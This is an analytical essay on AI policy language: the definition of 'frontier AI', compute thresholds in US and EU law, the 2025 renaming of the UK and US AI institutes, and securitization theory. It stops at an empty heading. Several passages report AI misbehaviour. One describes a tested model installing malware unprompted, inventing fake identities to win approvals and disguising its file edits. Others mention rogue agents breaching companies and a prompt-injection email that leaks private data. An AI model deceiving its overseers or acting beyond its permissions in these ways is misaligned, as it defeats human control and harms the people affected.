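One section of the June 2026 order deals with "frontier" models. Officials had adopted that word only three years earlier, soon after *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave it a new definition. The paper used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks.) Such a model might let an amateur make a chemical weapon, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving people. Because the list includes ordinary crime as well as something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, a legislator who worried only about criminals could still accept the category.

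The word "frontier" was in use long before the 2023 definition. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a history of the term, quotes a 1955 example of "frontier technology", about guided missiles, from the Oxford English Dictionary. News reports used "frontier AI" from 2018, and several of the early ones were Chinese. In March of that year, China's science minister promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", by which he meant advanced research. The term was mostly a compliment until the 2023 definition added the idea of danger.

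The paper had 24 authors, from universities, think tanks, a law firm and the AI industry. Eight listed an affiliation with an AI developer (four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere For AI), and a ninth had contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. The authors cautioned that neither they individually nor their employers necessarily endorsed everything in it. The people they thanked for comments included Muehlhauser, who had asked LessWrong for alternatives to "Friendly AI" in 2014.

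### Why regulate the model

Many of the AI rules that governments had proposed by 2023 covered particular settings where people use AI, such as police stations or power plants. Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models needed their own rules, starting before anyone used the models, because of three problems.

One problem, called "unexpected capabilities", is that a model's developers may not know what it can do, even after they release it. For example, users discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger, although researchers disputed this.

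Another problem was "deployment safety". Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can send an innocent-looking email containing instructions that make the recipient's AI assistant hand over private data. Developers also often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a company newsletter and a propaganda campaign both call for persuasive writing.

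The remaining problem was "proliferation". The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but far less to run or copy. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to a language model called LLaMA. Within a week people had posted its weights on several websites, after which no regulator could have recalled the model if it had turned out to be dangerous. The next month, researchers at Stanford turned LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

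Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to find out what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. Developers would assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. They called self-regulation an important first step but doubted it would be enough. They considered letting a supervisory authority punish companies that broke the standards, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They also warned that badly designed rules could stifle innovation.

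### From a paper to a summit

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted the term "frontier" for themselves when they announced an industry body to promote good safety practices and share information with governments. Their joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Yet only organisations that already developed and deployed frontier models could join.

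The Forum defines a frontier model as one that is better than its rivals, without reference to danger. Companies would also like their customers to see their models this way.

The British government corrected the definition that autumn while preparing for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The addition of "match" meant that the best existing systems counted. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples.

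The summit's agenda introduced the danger separately. The government chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and each country's own policies. The same introduction describes AI safety as preventing and mitigating every kind of harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic. By 2023 "safety" was too broad to set the agenda for a two-day summit, so "frontier" narrowed it. The word "existential" was meant to do roughly the same in "AI existential safety", but "frontier" didn't require ministers to talk about extinction.

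The countries that attended agreed on somewhat broader wording in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation critically important. They also included some narrow AI (systems for a single kind of task) that could cause harm and was as capable as the leading models.

### Turning the word into a number

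The phrase "today's most advanced models" is precise enough for a conference but not for a law, because a company has to know whether the law applies to a model before training it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. They suggested starting with models that need a very large amount of computing power to train, and in a footnote they gave a figure of 10²⁶ operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. The figure was attractive because it was perhaps more than anyone had yet used. They did not claim that anything dangerous happens at that level.

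President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the same threshold three months later but used the term "dual-use foundation model". The order applied this term to broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that had dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to have them, even if the models had safeguards against misuse.

American states later combined the training compute threshold with the word "frontier". Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* compares their laws with the European Union's. If a firm with annual revenue of $200 million trained a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would be below the American threshold of 10²⁶ but above the European one of 10²⁵.

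| Rule | Threshold for the model | Test of the firm's size | Result for this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Strictest rules only from $500 million in revenue | Not a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in California | As in California | Not a frontier model |
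| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Not a frontier model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | None | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

In Europe the firm can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the United States has no such presumption.

If the firm uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for its next model, that model is a frontier model in all three states, but the strictest rules still don't apply because the firm is too small. If its revenue then rises to $600 million, those rules do apply, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

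New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. It also required the training to have cost at least $100 million in computing, and it covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it removed the provision on distillation, the easiest way around the threshold.

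### Regulating a few companies

A government that proposes to regulate AI has to explain how the rules will affect banks with credit-scoring programs, university laboratories and new companies with chatbots. If it proposes to regulate only frontier AI, it can tell nearly all of them that they won't be affected. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, which is not a statement of policy, predicted that in the short term only a few companies would have the resources to build such models, and that open-source models would improve but lag behind them. California's revenue test further reassures small firms, including any that train a very large model.

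Developers who publish their models benefit from rules limited to frontier models only while their own models remain behind the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release an important public good, partly because it lets academics study large models and hold their makers to account. But they thought it might be prudent to hold back frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities from open release until developers had shown they could release them safely. The statutes can have some of this effect without mentioning open source, since a large company that publishes a model above the threshold is still a frontier developer.

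The category also lets politicians act on AI before deciding what they think about AI in general. Britain could hold an international summit on frontier models while still working out its domestic approach to other AI. A legislator who opposes a broad AI law can still vote for a narrower one on the grounds that it covers only frontier models.

### A boundary that moves

"Frontier" is a relative term, which complicates any definition of frontier AI. Under the Bletchley wording, a model stops being frontier AI once enough better models appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed. If it could help somebody make a nerve agent in 2023, it still can. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a forum post for people who work on AI governance, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that models behind the frontier deserve attention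 too.

A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem. Models never leave the category and new ones keep entering it, so a law meant for a handful of systems may end up covering hundreds. When Biden signed his order, no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

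The United States made the same mistake in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially defined them as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials had to change the figure six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept getting faster, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI. The review calls this problem "governance misspecification". Lawmakers choose something measurable as a stand-in for what worries them, and then the technology changes and the measure no longer indicates the concern.

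Training compute already tracks capability less closely than it did. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question. Two equally capable models can therefore fall under different rules. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

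A definition based on capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a company can test capabilities only once the model exists, and the tests may miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. That risk was one reason for defining frontier AI by what a model *could* do. Before training starts, a company can estimate how many operations it will take. This number is crude but useful for deciding whom to examine, as long as nobody treats it as proof of what a model can do. The EU's arrangement comes fairly close to this, since it starts with a number, allows arguments about capability, and lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

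### The frontier as a metaphor

Other critics object to the word "frontier" itself. In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) called for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, examines the word's colonial associations. Settlers called the land empty, and the word "frontier" made taking it sound like exploring. Schneier and Sanders recall that American historians long treated the western frontier as the source of the country's self-reliance and democracy, and only in recent decades generally acknowledged what it had done to the people who already lived there.

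Schneier and Sanders think the frontier metaphor gives AI companies a "permission structure" like that of the gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to stake private claims to what they found. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing and pictures, often under copyright, without knowing whether courts would allow it. Schneier and Sanders also mention the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to sort data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse. In their view, talk of a frontier hides such harms by making growth seem free.

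The comparison describes some of the industry's conduct well, but it doesn't show that the word "frontier" caused any of it. Companies copied books and hired cheap labour before "frontier AI" became a common phrase, and they might have done the same if their systems had been called "large models". "Frontier" can also mean a border rather than open country, and the metaphor doesn't always encourage lawlessness. The essay complained that Congress's inaction had left AI looking like the Wild West, but three states have since used "frontier" to identify the companies that must obey additional rules.

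### Who drew the boundary

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a participant and advocate of responsible AI, complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, and that most of its authors were not from OpenAI. The Chinese uses of 2018 are also evidence against Stilgoe's claim that OpenAI coined the term.

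His broader complaint doesn't depend on that. People at the leading companies helped write the definition, the companies then named their own association after it, and officials soon adopted very similar wording. When Britain's taskforce on foundation models took the name "Frontier AI", its announcement repeated a definition that some of the paper's authors had published in a blog post. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, reported that the Forum's founders wanted to help craft the new regulations.

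Companies that help define a regulated category may shape it to suit themselves. A licence costs a rich company little but may keep a new rival out. The revenue tests in the state laws work against this by putting the heaviest duties on incumbents, but they don't affect which subjects companies choose to discuss. An AI company may be more comfortable discussing the hypothetical use of its model to make a bioweapon than the copyright of the books it trained on.

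### The hiring program again

The biased hiring program is far from the frontier. It may run on an office laptop, but it can still reject hundreds of qualified people. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at Sheffield, argued in 2023 that systems used in policing, justice, job interviews and airports had already proved inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that might never exist distracted people from regulating these systems. The day before the summit, Stilgoe and others held a fringe event on policing, workers' rights, privacy and other matters that were not the summit's focus.

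Supporters of the category reply that they never meant it to cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention and that frontier rules should complement that work. Maldonado similarly distinguishes frontier statutes, which deal with mass casualties or damage in the billions, from civil rights and privacy laws, which deal with how an employer or a landlord uses a system, however it was built. An Illinois applicant who suspects that the hiring program discriminated against them would use the state's Human Rights Act rather than SB 315.

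This division is reasonable if the other laws exist and somebody enforces them. The EU put both kinds of rules into one Act. In the United States, a state can pass a frontier law and tell voters it has dealt with AI, even if it has done nothing for the applicant.

The argument for starting with the most capable models is that severe dangers are likely to appear there first. The UK government wrote of a small set of harms that were most likely to arise at the frontier. The proliferation problem is a reason to look for them early: once a leading model can do something dangerous, cheaper copies may be able to do it within a year or two. Examining a few leading models may therefore be the last convenient chance to find the danger before it spreads. The Centre for Future Generations also defended the summit's focus, arguing that frontier AI behaves in unexpected ways that are hard to fix. However,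 one of its examples was a self-driving car that endangers other road users, which is not a general-purpose model.

Narrow systems are the main exception to the argument. When researchers told a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such programs out of their definition because people who build them for harmful purposes do so knowingly, so a government can apply more specific laws and hold them liable. A different law might therefore suit the drug program better, but a catastrophe could still start outside the frontier, which may be why the Bletchley Declaration included some narrow AI.

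### Why "frontier" outlasted "safety"

In 2025 the American government removed the word "Safety" from the name of its AI institute. That September, California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois followed with their own frontier laws. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses California's definition. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

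Unlike the federal government, the states kept using "safety". New York's law on frontier models is called RAISE, for "Responsible AI Safety and Education", which combines the older names "responsible AI" and "AI safety". In Washington, "safety" had become associated with the previous administration's politics and with limits on the industry. "Frontier" had no such history. It describes a class of products without implying that anything is wrong with them, and it flatters their makers more than "dual-use foundation model" does. The patriotic associations that Schneier and Sanders dislike probably also made the term appealing to American politicians.

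Making Science Public compares the term "frontier AI" to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest either pioneering work or an existential threat. A president who promises not to burden the industry can therefore use the same term as his security officials, who can use it to mean a threat. The White House used both senses in the June order, which sets up voluntary arrangements for examining frontier models before release and rules out basing compulsory licences on those arrangements.

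The word "frontier" doesn't specify a particular danger, so each government can choose its own. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the NSA's tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would be a frontier model under California's definition but might not be a covered model under the federal one.

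## AI security and the institutes renamed in 2025

People use "AI security" to mean three things: testing whether a model can hack into computers, as NSA officials do; stopping thieves from copying the model, which is an engineer's job; and a minister's concern that a rival country will build a better one. Speakers often switch between these meanings in the same speech.

### Three uses of the word

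Computer scientists usually use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack. If a hospital trains a chatbot on its patients' records, an attacker who gets it to recite somebody's diagnosis has breached its security, even if the chatbot never gives anyone bad medical advice. Police officers are more likely to mean protecting people from attacks that use AI. A fraudster can use a program to imitate a young man's voice and ask his grandmother for money, without breaking into anything. Officials in defence and foreign ministries often use the term to refer to AI as a source of national power. A government may forbid a company to sell a model abroad even though the model works perfectly and no customer has misused it.

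Researchers have tried to separate security from safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but notes that official usage doesn't always follow this division. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts stopping people from using AI "for nefarious purposes" as safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes the two by what people are trying to protect. Safety work tries to prevent harm from system failures, while security work protects particular parts or properties of the system, sometimes without much regard to what harm a breach would cause. One often depends on the other. For example, training a hospital's chatbot not to give dangerous advice does little good if a stranger can rewrite its instructions.

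Bostrom's treacherous turn is hard to place in either scheme. The makers don't intend it, so it resembles a safety failure, but the machine behaves like an insider attacker. So when an official changes "safety" to "security", readers can't tell from the word alone whether loss of control is still on the agenda.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how politicians turn ordinary issues into security issues, a process known as securitization. Someone with authority claims that something people value, such as the nation, is in danger of destruction. Securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then take exceptional measures that the audience would normally reject. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial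 general intelligence, calls the claim itself a "securitizing move".

Suppose a minister tells parliament that an enemy could use foreign-made telephone equipment to paralyse the country, and asks for the power to remove it without debate or compensation. The minister has securitized telephone equipment if parliament agrees, but the issue remains one of ordinary politics if parliament sends the bill to a committee that asks about the cost.

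Securitization theory is about why governments treat some dangers, real or imaginary, as emergencies and handle others routinely. Terrorists killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, while traffic accidents kill about 150,000 a year in just 56 countries, yet governments handle traffic through ordinary laws. Many scholars consider securitization harmful because it shields the people in charge from scrutiny. Others want more of it for climate change because emergencies get money and attention. Later scholars added that an issue can also become a security matter through agencies' routine monitoring and paperwork.

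### Four names for a British team

The British government's AI team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after a kind of software. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the most advanced examples of that software, and then, in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute, after a goal. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

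Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the fourth name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an international summit in Paris. The 2023 summit at Bletchley had been called the AI Safety Summit, but the French called theirs the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates in Paris that he had not come "to talk about AI safety", which he noted was the earlier conference's title, but to talk about "AI opportunity". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the new name as part of a British strategy of falling into line with President Trump.

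The timing fits that explanation, but Kyle gave other reasons. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. He also wrote in the letter that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no evidence.

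Kyle also presented security as good for business. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so get more of the economy to use it. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its chatbot, Claude, could improve public services.

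The institute's new partnerships were mostly with defence and police bodies. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess advanced models for abilities with both civilian and military uses. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on research that included how abusers use AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with these through work on responsible AI adoption and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination.

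### What the critics feared

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear who would now deal with them. Kyle later sent the letter that named the other programmes, but these answer only part of the complaint. They may help a vendor repair a biased hiring program, but they don't replace a team of scientists who can examine the leading models before release.

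Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried about the data that companies use to train their models. He said that if the government lost interest in the subject, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that the government would not take security seriously enough. In her statement on the renaming, Khlaaf (2025) said that advanced models have weaknesses of their own and that an enemy may be able to extract sensitive information from their training data. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear such models for military use before they were ready. She wanted testers without industry partnerships, but the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name.

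*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) develops this objection. Since the Cold War, engineers have judged nuclear and defence systems against accepted limits on how much risk society will tolerate, but nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. The paper argues that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own, distorted by talk of an arms race and by speculative existential risks. The word "security" can therefore suggest a stricter standard than anyone has applied. The AI Security Institute has no power to approve or ban a model, but a general might still be reassured to hear that it had tested one.

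### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Security had been its main emphasis, but Meyer points out that it had also looked at how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services. It had invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects. The institute's work did change, because the government dropped them as a focus.

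Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed interested in AI running out of control. This was a fair reading of the press release, which doesn't mention the subject. But ten days later, Kyle wrote to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this.

The institute's work later in 2025 supports the letter. It started the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment and control, and in December it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Much of the report is about hacking and weapons. Models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9 percent in 2023, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, Kyle's former department. The institute's testers needed several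 hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. But the institute also looked for abilities that would let a model act on its own. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that it found early signs of them in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had behaved harmfully of its own accord.

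By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's model Mythos, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. During the test, Mythos tried to install malicious software, although nobody had specifically told it to. It invented fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, then rewrote files so that they looked harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

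The institute's testers often remove restrictions that the public versions of models have, so the result doesn't show how often Mythos would do this for an ordinary customer. But it does show that a body with "security" in its name was still looking for misaligned behaviour. The behaviour it found is hard to classify as either an unintended failure or a deliberate attack, because no person intended the attack, but in some sense the model did.

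Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said in October 2026 that it would also prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. This made loss of control a concern for emergency planners as well as researchers.

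### From Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety" but did not add "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security", but he also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

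CAISI's tasks covered all three meanings of AI security. It would help companies protect their systems, test whether models could assist with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and assess how America compared with its competitors. It would look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour in the AI of "adversaries". It would also oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples did not include loss of control, which was much harder to demonstrate in June 2025 than a model's knowledge of chemistry.

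Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the fact that its core mission had survived and saw this as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

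For most of the first year, the staff's daily work supported the first view. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. The word "safety" remained in the job title of Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, whose definition of alignment had spread through the field in 2018.

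The White House's treatment of the center supports Carvao's view. In April 2026 it forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

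### "Innovation and security" in June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. If the NSA classes a model as a covered frontier model, its developer may choose to let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. In the order, he also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can find software flaws and distribute fixes, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain tools to defend themselves.

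Most of this protects computers from people who attack them with AI. The order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which assumes that a person intended the break-in. Two months later, officials finalised arrangements for voluntary testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that this was only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Testing for hacking ability is relevant to such agents too, since a model that can't hack can't do so on its own initiative, but the tests don't show whether a capable model would try.

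In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House claimed to strike "the right balance between innovation and national security", which implies that more of one means less of the other. Kyle had argued that people would use more AI if the government dealt with its dangers, so the two governments both used the word "security" but made different assumptions about its economic effects.

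National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, and some of their colleagues complained that the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the center. By November its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both headlines still called it a center for AI safety, although it had been renamed twice since "safety" was in its name.

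### How far AI became a security issue

The four parts of the theory can be compared in the two countries.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Kyle, at a security conference | Trump, Lutnick and security officials |
| What is in danger | Citizens, democratic institutions and the British "way of life" | Government computers, critical infrastructure and the American lead in AI |
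| Audience | Parliament, the public and AI companies | Federal agencies and AI companies |
| Measures | A criminal misuse team, defence partnerships and voluntary testing | Classified tests, a halt to public reports and limits on who may use some models |

In Britain, a speaker presented a threat and met no strong opposition from the audience, but the government took no exceptional measures. A minister can create a research team or rename an institute without an emergency. The British case better fits the quieter form of securitization, in which intelligence officials and police researchers gradually make an issue part of their work.

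The American government went further and, earlier in 2026, blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among advisers, cabinet members, business leaders and others the president listened to. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Critics of securitization expect this kind of urgent decision, made outside the usual procedure. But the government refused to require developers to obtain licences, so its exceptional measures applied to particular models and not to the whole industry.

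The government also accepted a much smaller threat than extinction. In September 2026 leading figures in AI warned of a credible threat to humanity, and Trump dismissed their concerns. Their warning was a securitizing move in the fullest sense, since it concerned the survival of the human species, but it failed to persuade the audience that mattered most. Officials may be more willing to listen to a researcher who calls her work "AI security", but perhaps only about threats such as hacking.

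*High vs. Low AGI* predicts that people will resist treating AI as a security threat in fields where they have direct experience of it, and will accept the claim more easily where the danger is abstract. Bias fits the prediction, since people know it from job applications and welfare offices, and no government called it an emergency. Hacking and extinction fit less well, because officials seem to have wanted a danger that could be demonstrated. According to Hindustan Times, models such as Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, threw the administration's hands-off policy into disarray, while the more abstract warning about humanity had little effect.

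*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which studies the United States, the European Union and China, finds that governments may talk about the dangers of AI in similar ways and still govern it quite differently. It argues that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but not what officials did with it afterwards. Britain and America are also examples, since both governments moved from "safety" to the language of national security, but one institute then published a long report while the other stopped publishing.

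### Money, access and secrecy

According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The security framing can't explain the difference, because both bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and both work on national security. But the framing may have made the British institute easier to keep. A Conservative prime minister founded it and a Labour minister renamed it. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, was proposing at the United Nations that it play a leading role in AI regulation and safety.

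Access to models is a less certain gain. Security officials have good reasons to want early access to powerful models, and companies agreed to provide it. But a government that considers a model important to national security also has a reason to keep it from other countries. In September 2026, according to Business Standard, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute confirmed in a letter that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

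Three weeks later, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the government did not list them all. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and Narayan conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

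The loss of openness is clearest in America. CAISI, a civilian agency, used to share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the newspaper that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. In November the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary tests, despite an agreement with a campaign group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of the best ways to attack a power station would help attackers, and the clearinghouse can pass on repairs without publishing one. But outsiders can't check a classified test, so they have to trust that it measured the right thing and that officials didn't ignore the result.

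Security language also suits cooperation among allies better than cooperation with rivals. Kyle wanted "the democratic world" to rally to keep its lead in AI. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on the "Science of AI Safety" as one on "AI security". They planned to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes America, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). That is a sensible way to share evidence about Chinese hackers, but a poor way to warn China about a model that deceives its makers, even though such a model would endanger China too.

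Institutes with different names can still work together. Australia still has an AI Safety Institute, which signed an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute in May 2026. Both governments said they wanted to track how people could use advanced AI in cyberattacks and how it could strengthen defences. The British institute also shares its methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security".

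People harmed by biased AI have more reason to worry about the change. Under Sunak's description, the British institute might have examined a model that employers use to sort job applications. Under Kyle's, the new misuse team would be interested in a criminal who used that model to defraud applicants, but not in an employer who used it to reject them unfairly.

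## Super Intelligence as the US government's word for AI

The American testing center got its latest name from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's word for all AI.

Trump took more than a year to settle on the term. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he asked users of his social network, Truth Social, to choose between superior, extreme and supreme intelligence. "Superior" won, according to Key4biz's *Trump*, but three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word would be "super", which was not one of the options.

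### What the order requires

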